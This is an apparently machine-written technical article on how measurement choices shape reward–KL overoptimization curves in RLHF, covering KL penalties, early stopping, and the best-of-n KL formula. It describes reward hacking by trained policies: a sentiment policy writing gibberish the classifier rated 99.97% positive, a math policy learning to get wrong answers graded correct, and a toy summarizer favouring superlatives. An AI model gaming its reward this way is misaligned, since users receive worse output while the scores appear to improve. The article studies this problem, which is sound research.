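# Measuring reward against KL divergence: how measurement choices shape overoptimization curves

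## What a reward–KL curve measures

Researchers use reward–KL curves to judge methods for steering a language model toward responses that people prefer. The vertical axis shows a score for the quality of the model's responses, and the horizontal axis shows how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. A method counts as better if it reaches a higher score at the same distance, and a curve that rises and then falls is a sign that the optimization went too far. Both conclusions depend on how the researchers measured the score and the distance.

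### Policies, reward models and two ways to optimize

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a rule of behavior is called a policy. Optimization starts from the reference policy, which is usually a pretrained model that its developers have fine-tuned on examples of good responses.

Nobody can write a formula that measures how good a summary is or how helpful an answer is, so developers train a model to score them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better. They then trained a network, called the reward model, to give each summary a numerical score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which summary people prefer. If summaries y and y′ have scores r(y) and r(y′), the predicted probability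 that people prefer y is 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary.

Two common ways to use a reward model are reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the weights. The kept response has its own probability distribution, so best-of-n also defines a policy, and a larger n means stronger optimization.

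### Proxy reward and gold reward

A reward model is an imperfect copy of the preferences it was trained on. The proxy reward is the score being optimized, and the gold reward is the score that stands for the truth. Ideally people would supply the gold reward, but a curve needs many measurements and human labels are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people, defined its scores as the truth, and trained smaller proxies on its labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

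Suppose, as a toy example, that out of 1,000 summaries the reference policy writes 799 dull ones, 200 careful ones and one that is just a string of superlatives. The proxy scores these three kinds 0, 1 and 2. The gold scores are 0, 1 and −1, because the proxy gives a high score to superlatives that readers don't value. Mild optimization mostly replaces dull summaries with careful ones, which raises both the average proxy reward and the average gold reward. Under stronger optimization, superlatives become the most common output because their proxy score is twice that of careful summaries. The average gold reward rises from 0.20 to about 0.69 and then falls below zero, while the average proxy reward keeps rising toward 2.

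Overoptimization is the regime in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model has improved at its objective, but the objective was wrong. Stiennon and colleagues saw the pattern with human judges. They trained summarizers with a range of penalties on distance from the reference policy and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

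### KL divergence

The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For an optimized policy π and a reference policy π₀ it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y to a prompt, and researchers then average over prompts. In words: draw responses from the optimized policy, ask how many times likelier each has become than it was under the reference policy, and average the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

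Suppose a model has only two possible responses, and the reference policy π₀ gives each half the time. After optimization, the new policy π gives the first response 90% of the time. The divergence KL(π‖π₀) is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always gave the first response would have a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for this model. The direction matters because KL is not strictly a distance; in the 90% case, KL(π₀‖π) is 0.51 nats.

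The KL divergence is larger for real models because each word of a response adds to it. A long response can reach many nats even if no single word choice has changed much. At 10 nats, a typical response from the optimized policy is about 22,000 times more likely than it was before optimization.

### The best possible trade

Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually includes a penalty for distance. The policy maximizes

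E[r] − λKL(π‖π₀),

where the expectation is over the policy's own responses and λ sets the price of a nat. (Many papers write β for λ, and some write the price as 1/β.) This problem has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

When a policy maximizes expected reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the reference policy, its probability for each response is the reference probability times the exponential of reward over λ, divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one. A large λ barely changes the reference policy, and a small λ puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

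The proof takes two lines, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a compact version. Solve the definition of q for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z, and put that into the objective. The reference policy cancels out of the logarithms and what remains is

E[r] − λKL(π‖π₀) = λ log Z − λKL(π‖q).

The term λ log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is greatest only at π = q.

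From this it follows that tilted policies trace the frontier, meaning the highest proxy reward attainable at each KL divergence. Since q beats every other policy π on the penalized objective, a rearrangement gives

E_π[r] ≤ E_q[r] + λ( KL(π‖π₀) − KL(q‖π₀) ).

On a plot of reward against KL, the right-hand side is a straight line of slope λ through q's point. Every other policy lies on or below this line. No policy with the same KL as q therefore has a higher reward, and the frontier is tangent to the line at q. Lowering λ moves q outward along the frontier to where the slope is gentler, so each further nat adds less reward than the one before. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives the same family of policies from a fixed limit on KL instead of a penalty, with λ as the limit's Lagrange multiplier.

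Tilting the toy summarizer by its proxy reward gives these values:

| λ | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 1/3 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 1/4 | 1.91 | 1.15 | 0.54 |
| 1/5 | 3.06 | 1.40 | 0.15 |
| 1/6 | 4.48 | 1.66 | −0.34 |

Between λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4, the proxy reward rises by 0.47 over 1.40 nats, a slope of 0.34, which is close to the 1/3 in the row between them. The gold column does not follow this rule, because these policies are optimal for the proxy and the theorem applies only to the score being optimized.

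Real training may not reach the frontier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) published an early reward–KL plot for a small model whose reward was a sentiment classifier. They estimated the frontier by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and weighting them by exp(reward/λ). PPO runs of 2 million episodes fell well short of this frontier, and longer training closed most of the gap. In theory λ determines the KL divergence, but in practice runs with the same λ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted λ during training to hit a target KL.

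### Why the axis often shows a square root

Many published curves have the square root of KL on the horizontal axis. A special case shows why. Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tilting multiplies this bell curve by exp(r/λ). Completing the square in the exponent shows that the result is another bell curve of the same width with mean μ + σ²/λ, so the gain in reward is σ²/λ.

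The tilt depends on a response only through its reward, so the divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between the two bell curves. For normal distributions of equal width that is the squared shift over 2σ², which comes to σ²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ leaves

gain = σ√(2KL).

With σ = 1, a reward gain of 2 requires 2 nats of KL, a gain of 4 requires 8, and a gain of 6 requires 18. The frontier is a straight line when plotted against the square root of KL. When plotted against KL itself, its slope is σ/√(2KL), which equals λ.

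Mroueh showed that σ√(2KL) is also a ceiling for every policy, regardless of training method, if the tails of the reward distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This follows from the identity in the last section. No policy's penalized objective exceeds λ log Z, and for such rewards λ log Z is at most μ + σ²/(2λ). The gain is therefore at most λKL + σ²/(2λ) for every λ, and minimizing over λ gives σ√(2KL). Heavier tails allow larger gains; in one class that Mroueh treats, the ceiling has an extra term proportional to KL. Bounded rewards allow smaller gains at large KL. The toy summarizer's proxy reward, for example, can never exceed 2.

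*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that, for any distribution, the tilted policy's gain is exactly λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. This formula refutes the idea that square-root scaling holds for all rewards, but the paper overstates the result by presenting it as a refutation of the law. In the Gaussian case, both divergences are σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is σ²/λ, which still grows as the square root of the KL divergence.

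Researchers saw the straight line in experiments before anyone had this explanation for it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noticed that reward grew roughly in proportion to √KL during training, and guessed that the line might be an upper bound. They explained it differently. For a small change of policy, reward shifts in proportion to the change and KL in proportion to its square, so reward grows as √KL whatever the rewards look like. The gain is about ρσ√(2KL), where ρ is the correlation, across the reference policy's responses, between a response's reward and the relative change in its probability. A straight line on a square-root axis is therefore weak evidence that a method is near the frontier, because a method with low ρ also produces one at first, with a lower slope.

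### Why anyone measures KL

The KL penalty was in use before reward–KL plots were. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. When they dropped the penalty in the sentiment task, the policy wrote gibberish that the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward model, because the policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring response and loses the variety of the original model.

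KL is also a proxy for how well a model keeps its abilities, though the evidence for this is mixed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks and found that KL from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model forgot of its old ones. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) checked the link across several models, methods and datasets and found a correlation of only 0.52, with less forgetting at some larger divergences. Both papers used KL(π₀‖π), the reverse of the direction used in reward–KL plots. A model further to the right on such a plot has probably lost more of its original abilities, but we can't tell how much more from its KL.

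Third, KL serves as a budget. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert describes much research on such training as the study of how to spend a "KL budget". In Aouad and colleagues' model, the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, since a larger budget risks overoptimization. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL without improving reward.

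Developers can log KL divergence during training without penalizing it. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that many recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, do not penalize divergence from a reference policy. Training has shifted toward rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models.

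### Four choices behind every plot

A reward–KL curve depends on four choices, each of which can change its shape or the order of the methods on it. The first is the source of the points, which can be successive snapshots of a single training run (a checkpoint curve), separate runs that each finish under a different penalty (a penalty sweep), or best-of-n at different values of n. The second is how to compute KL. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so researchers average log-ratios over a sample or, for best-of-n, use a formula. The third is who or what evaluates the responses. This may be a gold reward model, an AI judge, human raters, or a second reward model trained on held-out comparisons, which Bai and colleagues used as an easy check on the first. The fourth is the distance measure, which may be KL, its square root or something else, and two policies that are close on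 one measure can be far apart on another.

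## Checkpoints or separate runs: the 2022 finding that KL penalties do not help

The points on a reward–KL curve often come either from checkpoints of one run or from a sweep of separate runs with different KL penalties. Stiennon and colleagues used such a sweep for their human-judged summarizers, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) is a more recent example, with points taken at the end of training. Bai and colleagues found their straight line during training. The two kinds of curve are interchangeable only if a run stopped early at a given KL is as good as a penalized run that settles there. Gao and colleagues reported in 2022 that the early-stopped run does as well on gold reward.

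### The 2022 setup

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models and the prompts from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Their reference policy was fine-tuned on human demonstrations and had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments. The gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies but dropped them because they barely beat chance.

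The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 10% of which were used for validation. It always labelled the response with the higher gold score as better, however small the margin. Gao and colleagues had tried drawing the labels at random instead, but the results were noisier. Deterministic labels don't record how close a comparison was, so the proxies' scores came out on the wrong scale.

Gao and colleagues corrected this after the experiments. They rescaled each proxy to fit the gold model's probabilities on the validation pairs, shifted every reward model so that the reference policy averaged zero, and gave the gold scores unit variance. None of this affects which response best-of-n picks. It probably had no effect on PPO either, because the Adam optimizer compensates for the scale of the reward. That reasoning does not apply to penalized runs, where multiplying the reward by ten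 is the same as dividing λ by ten, so penalty coefficients are hard to compare across reward models.

Only one experiment used a KL penalty in its PPO runs, so nearly all the reinforcement learning curves in the paper come from checkpoints of unpenalized runs.

### Two fitted formulas

Write d for the square root of KL. Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward with

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d),

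where α and β are coefficients to be estimated from the data. They picked these forms by trial and error. For best-of-n they had looked only at n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the formula then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy. For PPO a single α was enough for all proxy sizes, and β fell as the proxy grew.

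Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β exp(α/β − 1). The location of the PPO peak is very sensitive to α/β. If α/β rises from 3 to 4, d at the peak increases by a factor of 2.7 and KL by a factor of 7.4.

The PPO formula can't be right near the origin. Its slope is α − β − β log d, which grows without limit as d approaches zero. But when the policy changes only slightly, the gain in any score is at most √(2KL) times that score's standard deviation. The gold scores have unit variance, so gold reward can rise by at most about 1.41 per unit of d there. The formula exceeds this bound wherever α − β log d is greater than 1.41.

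Gao and colleagues noted the infinite slope and tried other formulas. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a finite slope, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), also has a finite slope but needs a third coefficient. Its best fits had a small γ, which makes the power law nearly logarithmic.

The defect matters when someone uses the formula for short distances. Gao and colleagues did so to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh human comparisons and training a new reward model at intervals. Suppose that k such rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that the coefficients stay the same, and that the distances add up. The total is then

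R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting training into k rounds adds βd log k to the predicted reward, and this term grows without limit as k increases. Each round restarts on the impossibly steep part of the curve, so many short rounds look better than they could be. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result could hold only up to some maximum k.

### The penalty experiment

Gao and colleagues ran one experiment with KL penalties, in which they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several penalty values. They plotted proxy and gold reward against KL for each run. At a given KL, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward, but the gold curves coincided.

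A stronger KL penalty made KL level off sooner, and gold reward levelled off with it. But an unpenalized run had the same gold reward when it reached that KL. Gao and colleagues described the penalty's effect on gold reward as "akin to early stopping". They left the penalty out of their other experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward at every KL.

Gao and colleagues had seen some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They also pointed out that even without a KL penalty, PPO's objective discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slows the growth of KL from the reference policy. The experiment therefore compares PPO with this built-in restraint alone to PPO with both the restraint and an explicit KL penalty. Gao and colleagues did not know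 why the built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

The paper's first author, leogao, wrote a forum post about it, and a reader asked in the comments whether an unpenalized model stopped at some KL is equivalent to a penalized model that converged there. According to the reply, the team had only observed that the gold curves overlapped, and had no data at hand on the KL between the two models. The overlap had not appeared with some other hyperparameters, but it had appeared again in other environments. The guess about the higher proxy reward was that heavily penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that "those extra steps do something weird."

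The overlap is only in gold reward. The penalized runs had higher proxy reward, which implies, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out, that they learned a different policy. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues nonetheless treat varying the penalty and varying the stopping point as equivalent in their setting, so they apply Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading to unpenalized runs. Their proxy curves contradict this. Korbak and colleagues' theorem describes the tilted policy, which has the highest possible proxy reward at its KL, so an unpenalized policy with less proxy reward than a penalized one at the same KL isn't the tilted policy.

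Another commenter pointed out that the finding must also have a limit. With enough data and parameters, the proxy would closely match the gold model, so more proxy reward at a given KL would also mean more gold reward. Either penalties start to help as proxies improve, or they stop giving more proxy reward at a given KL. In reply, Leogao leaned towards the second possibility.

### When early stopping is exactly a penalty

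There is an idealized kind of training in which the claim is a theorem. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number θ(y), called a logit, for every response y, and that π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). Write J for the expected reward. The derivative of J with respect to θ(y) is

π(y)(r(y) − J).

Ordinary gradient ascent changes each logit by η times this quantity, where η is the learning rate. Natural gradient ascent accounts for the very different effects that equal changes to two logits can have on the policy. It uses the Fisher matrix F, for which ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates the KL divergence caused by a small change Δ in the logits. For this policy, FΔ has entries π(y)(Δ(y) − Σ π(y′)Δ(y′)). The natural gradient is the Δ for which FΔ equals the ordinary gradient.

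Putting Δ = r into that expression gives π(y)(r(y) − J), which is the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient is therefore the reward itself, up to a constant that has no effect on the probabilities. Each step adds ηr(y) to the logit of y, and after t steps

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(ηt r(y)).

This is the tilted policy with λ = 1/(ηt). Every checkpoint of the unpenalized run is the exact optimum for some penalty, and longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty.

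*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies the update with multiplicative weights, a classical algorithm from online learning. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a continuous-time version for problems with a sequence of decisions, which is closer to how a language model writes token by token. The policy at time t is optimal under a KL penalty of strength 1/t, with the KL at each state weighted by how often the policy visits that state.

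Adding a KL penalty to natural gradient training changes the speed and the endpoint but not the path. Suppose the policy has tilted by an amount s, so that π is proportional to π₀ exp(sr). The penalty subtracts λ log(π/π₀) from the reward of each response, which leaves (1 − λs)r plus a constant. The next step, with step size η, therefore moves s to s + η(1 − λs). The tilt stops growing at s = 1/λ. Unpenalized checkpoints, penalized checkpoints and the endpoints of a penalty sweep all lie on one curve, whether the vertical axis shows proxy reward, gold reward or anything else.

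PPO somewhat resembles this. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that each natural gradient step maximizes η times the reward minus the KL from the previous policy, and PPO's built-in limit on each update plays a similar role. This resemblance does not explain the overlapping gold curves in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because if PPO had followed the tilted path, the proxy curves would have overlapped as well.

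### The ordinary gradient takes another path

The ordinary gradient contains an extra factor π(y), so common responses get a larger update than rare ones with the same advantage. The toy summarizer from the previous section shows how this affects a curve. Its dull summaries, careful summaries and strings of superlatives still have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and gold rewards of 0, 1 and −1, but the reference policy now writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The average proxy reward is then 0.6 and the average gold reward is 0.3.

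An ordinary gradient step changes the three logits in the proportions −0.30, 0.16 and 0.14. The logit for careful summaries increases slightly more than the logit for superlatives, despite their lower proxy reward, because careful summaries are four times as common. A natural gradient step changes the logits in the proportions 0, 1 and 2.

Fisher distance, which is √(2KL) for a small change of policy, is the best measure for comparing small movements. Per unit of this distance, the ordinary gradient at first gains 0.59 in proxy reward and 0.31 in gold reward. The tilt gains 0.66 in proxy reward but only 0.03 in gold reward, about a tenth of the gradient's gain. The tilt's proxy gain equals the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, which is the most that any small change can achieve per unit of distance.

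Following both paths further, with small steps and exact gradients, gives these values:

| KL (nats) | Proxy, ordinary gradient | Proxy, tilt | Gold, ordinary gradient | Gold, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.28 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.53 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.59 | −0.38 | −0.32 |

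The proxy columns differ by at most about 0.04, but the gold columns differ by as much as 0.2. With the ordinary gradient, gold reward climbs to about 0.42 at 0.13 nats and then falls, the usual overoptimization pattern. With the tilt, gold reward barely rises. The paths cross at about 0.64 nats, where the two policies are identical, and beyond that the ordinary gradient has the lower gold reward.

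Two researchers could measure this summarizer correctly and reach conflicting conclusions. One who trained it with the ordinary gradient and plotted its checkpoints would conclude that moderate optimization is worthwhile. Another who used the same algorithm with a range of penalties, training each run to the end, would get the results in the tilt's columns and conclude that any optimization does harm.

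Which path is better depends on whether the proxy's errors fall on common responses or rare ones, so the example doesn't show that early stopping is better in general. If we swap the gold scores of careful summaries and superlatives, the common response becomes the bad one and all the gold values change sign. The ordinary gradient then loses 0.31 per unit of distance, while the tilt loses 0.03.

Real models also differ from the toy in that all prompts share the same weights. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. With only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, they could calculate every probability exactly. A program rewarded the correct answer and, by design, certain wrong ones. Averaged over prompts, 12.8% of the initial model's rewarded answers were wrong. Tilting leaves the ratio between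 two equally rewarded answers unchanged, so this average would stay the same under a KL penalty of any strength if training reached the exact optimum.

Unpenalized training with the Adam optimizer behaved differently, and the result depended on how many prompts shared an error. When each wrong answer earned a reward on only one prompt, the share fell to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 prompts pushed that answer down. When the same wrong answer earned a reward on every prompt, the share ended at 16%, with a wide spread between runs. This dependence disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own parameters. The runs still left the tilted path, because the ordinary gradient favors the more common of two equally rewarded answers.

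Policy gradients have some tendency to stay close to the initial policy. Müller and Cayci proved that their idealized flow ends at whichever optimal policy diverges least from the initial one. *RL's Razor* makes a similar case for ordinary policy gradients without any penalty, with a proof in a simplified setting. In one experiment, a small network learned to tell even digits from odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Reinforcement learning damaged the network's other skill less than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels did. Supervised training on the labels that provably minimize KL did even less damage, so reinforcement learning probably came close to the minimum without reaching it.

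### Unfinished runs, step sizes and wasted KL

A penalty sweep shows the tilted policies only if every run has converged, and runs with weak penalties converge most slowly. Under natural gradient training with small steps, the tilt after time t is (1 − exp(−ληt))/λ. If training stops at ηt = 5, a run with λ = 1 reaches a tilt of 0.99, almost its final value of 1. With λ = 0.1 the run reaches 3.9 out of 10, and with λ = 0.01 it reaches 4.9 out of 100, so the last run is effectively an early-stopped one. This doesn't change the measured curve under natural gradient training, because every policy along the path lies on the same curve. With other algorithms, the sweep mixes converged policies at low KL with unconverged checkpoints at high KL.

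Checkpoints from a penalized run are even harder to interpret. At the start of training, the penalty has no effect on the gradient because the policy still equals the reference policy. The run therefore starts along the unpenalized path and later turns towards its own optimum, which it may overshoot. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the KL of a standard penalized run rose too far and then fell, leaving a hook in the reward–KL curve. In the PPO runs of *A Long Way to Go* (2023), KL usually fell during the last half of training. A run that overshot along the tilted path would retrace its own curve on the way back, so a hook is a sign that the policies were off that path. Stopping training at a target KL could end such a run before it has settled.

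In all of Gao and colleagues' penalized runs, KL rose more or less steadily, and it levelled off when the penalty was high. Only the ends of the runs that levelled off count as points of a penalty sweep. The rest of the overlap is between checkpoint curves from runs with different penalties.

A curve drawn from one run's checkpoints may look worse than one drawn from the final policies of shorter runs that each completed their own learning-rate schedule. Mid-run checkpoints are usually taken before the learning rate has fully decayed, when larger steps amplify the noise from sampling responses. With exact natural gradients, the schedule would only change the spacing of checkpoints along the curve, because λ is one over the sum of the learning rates so far.

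Large steps can also change where training ends up. In Li and colleagues' experiment with one wrong answer rewarded everywhere, the share of wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 60 points at 0.003, where it rose in all ten runs. The reward was nearly the same at both learning rates.

Drift unrelated to reward lowers an unpenalized checkpoint curve more than a penalty sweep's curve. Suppose a feature of the responses, such as a choice between two equivalent phrasings, is independent of everything that affects the scores. Any change in that feature adds its own KL to the total. If the proxy reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a policy on the frontier gains 2 at a KL of 2 nats. If half a nat of that KL comes from phrasing, the policy gains only √3, or about 1.73. Nothing reverses this drift in an unpenalized run. A penalized run removes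 it if training continues to convergence, because undoing the drift reduces KL without reducing reward.

This could explain why Gao and colleagues' penalized runs had more proxy reward at the same KL, but not why the gold curves overlapped. If the penalty only removed harmless drift, a penalized policy would be further along the same optimization path at each KL, so its gold reward would be higher before the peak and lower after it. Something else must have offset this effect, perhaps the odd behavior during the extra steps that leogao suspected.

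### Later tests of the penalty

The result has had one apparent replication. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained a 14-billion-parameter proxy on its scores. They then optimized an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the proxy with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies overoptimized similarly, which Liu and colleagues considered consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding.

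The evidence is limited because Liu and colleagues did not plot gold reward against KL, so they did not test whether the curves overlap. The penalties may also have been too weak to matter. The algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, at least as Liu and colleagues describe it for training the judges. If rewards are roughly normal, the optimum for λ = 0.1 is then at 1/(2 × 0.1²), or 50 nats, compared with a maximum of about 10 nats in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment.

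The most direct evidence against a general equivalence comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one set of experiments they trained Qwen models of three sizes to follow instructions, with GPT-4.1-Nano both labelling the proxy's training data and judging the results. They stopped every run early, according to its win rate during training. If gold reward depended only on KL, an unpenalized run would pass through the best KL on its way and early stopping would catch it there. Penalized and unpenalized runs should then tie. They did not:

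| Model size | Win rate without penalty | Win rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Part of the difference may come from tuning. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty at each size, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well. Still, the penalized runs did better at all three sizes.

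On school math problems, whether a KL penalty helped depended on the reward. When a small language model graded the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without a penalty learned to get wrong answers marked correct. It finished with 1.9% of its answers actually correct, compared with 55.5% with a penalty. Early stopping would probably have prevented some of this loss, because in a similar run with a smaller model, accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. When a program checked the answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy was more accurate without the penalty (52.1%) than with it (44.2%).

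Ackermann and colleagues also tested a variant that replaces the reference policy in the penalty with the current policy from time to time. In theory, i rounds with a penalty of λ end at the same policy as one round with λ/i, because tilting an already tilted policy adds the exponents. In practice, for a 1-billion-parameter summarizer, the variant beat ordinary penalties of every strength they tried on a plot of gold score against KL. Judged by the gold model, its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, against 62.2% for the ordinary penalty. The two methods did equally well for one larger model. If all these runs had reached their theoretical optima, the points would have fallen on a single curve, so the path that training takes evidently affects gold reward at a given KL.

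*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with another method, which is meant to keep the policy within the range of responses that the reward model can score reliably. Gold reward held up at large KL with this method, while runs with a KL penalty overoptimized at smaller KL for several penalty strengths.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* goes further in favor of the penalty, stating as a general rule that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. Overoptimization can mean either the gap between proxy and gold reward or the loss of gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that a higher penalty widened the gap at a given KL and had no effect on the loss. Ackermann and colleagues reported win rates that fit the rule better, but they did not compare the runs at equal KL.

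### What survives of the 2022 result

Gao and colleagues' observation holds for the setting they tested, with one policy size, one proxy size and one set of PPO hyperparameters. The fitted PPO formula is still a useful summary at moderate and large KL, though not near the origin. Liu and colleagues' experiment supports the weaker claim that a KL penalty does not always prevent overoptimization.

The claim that KL penalties do no more than early stopping is not true in general. It holds exactly for natural gradient training with a free logit for each response, but language models are not trained that way. Even in the original experiment, it held for gold reward but not for proxy reward. When one method's points are checkpoints and another's are finished runs, that difference alone may cause a gap between their curves, so a fair comparison has to produce both sets of points the same way.

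## Best-of-n against reinforcement learning: a formula that is only an upper bound

Best-of-n involves no training, so each point on its curve comes from a value of n rather than from a checkpoint or a penalty setting. Researchers measure the reward at each point by scoring the selected responses, but they have usually calculated the KL divergence with the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which depends only on n. It gives best-of-100 a KL of 3.62 nats whether the prompt asks for a poem or for the capital of France. The formula is exact only if the reference policy never repeats a response and the reward model never gives two responses the same score. Otherwise it overestimates the KL, which distorts comparisons between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

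### Where the formula comes from

Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's responses that have a lower proxy reward. If responses never repeat or tie, the rank of a random response from the reference policy is uniformly distributed. Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest rank. The highest rank is below u only if all n ranks are below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its probability density is the derivative of this, nuⁿ⁻¹, while the density under the reference policy is 1, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, the best responses become four times as likely and a median response half as likely.

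KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the kept responses, which is log n + (n−1)E[log u]. For a uniform u, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The highest of n ranks corresponds to the smallest of n such exponentials, whose mean is 1/n. So E[log u] is −1/n, and

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

A cruder method that kept only responses from the top 1/n of the ranking would have a KL divergence of exactly log n. Best-of-n sometimes returns a lower-ranked response, which makes its KL divergence almost a nat smaller when n is large.

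Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in an appendix in 2020, and Gao and colleagues took it from that appendix for all their best-of-n curves. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI blog post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, also explains the formula, with the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single response has a positive probability. A language model can't meet this condition, because it builds responses of limited length from a finite vocabulary. Most users of the formula did not ask how much this violation matters. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites six earlier works that treat the formula as an equality.

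### Repeated responses and tied scores

Beirami and colleagues disproved the equality by working out the exact probabilities. Suppose every response has a different score, and let F(y) be the probability that a random response from the reference policy π₀ scores no higher than y. Best-of-n then keeps y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − (F(y) − π₀(y))ⁿ.

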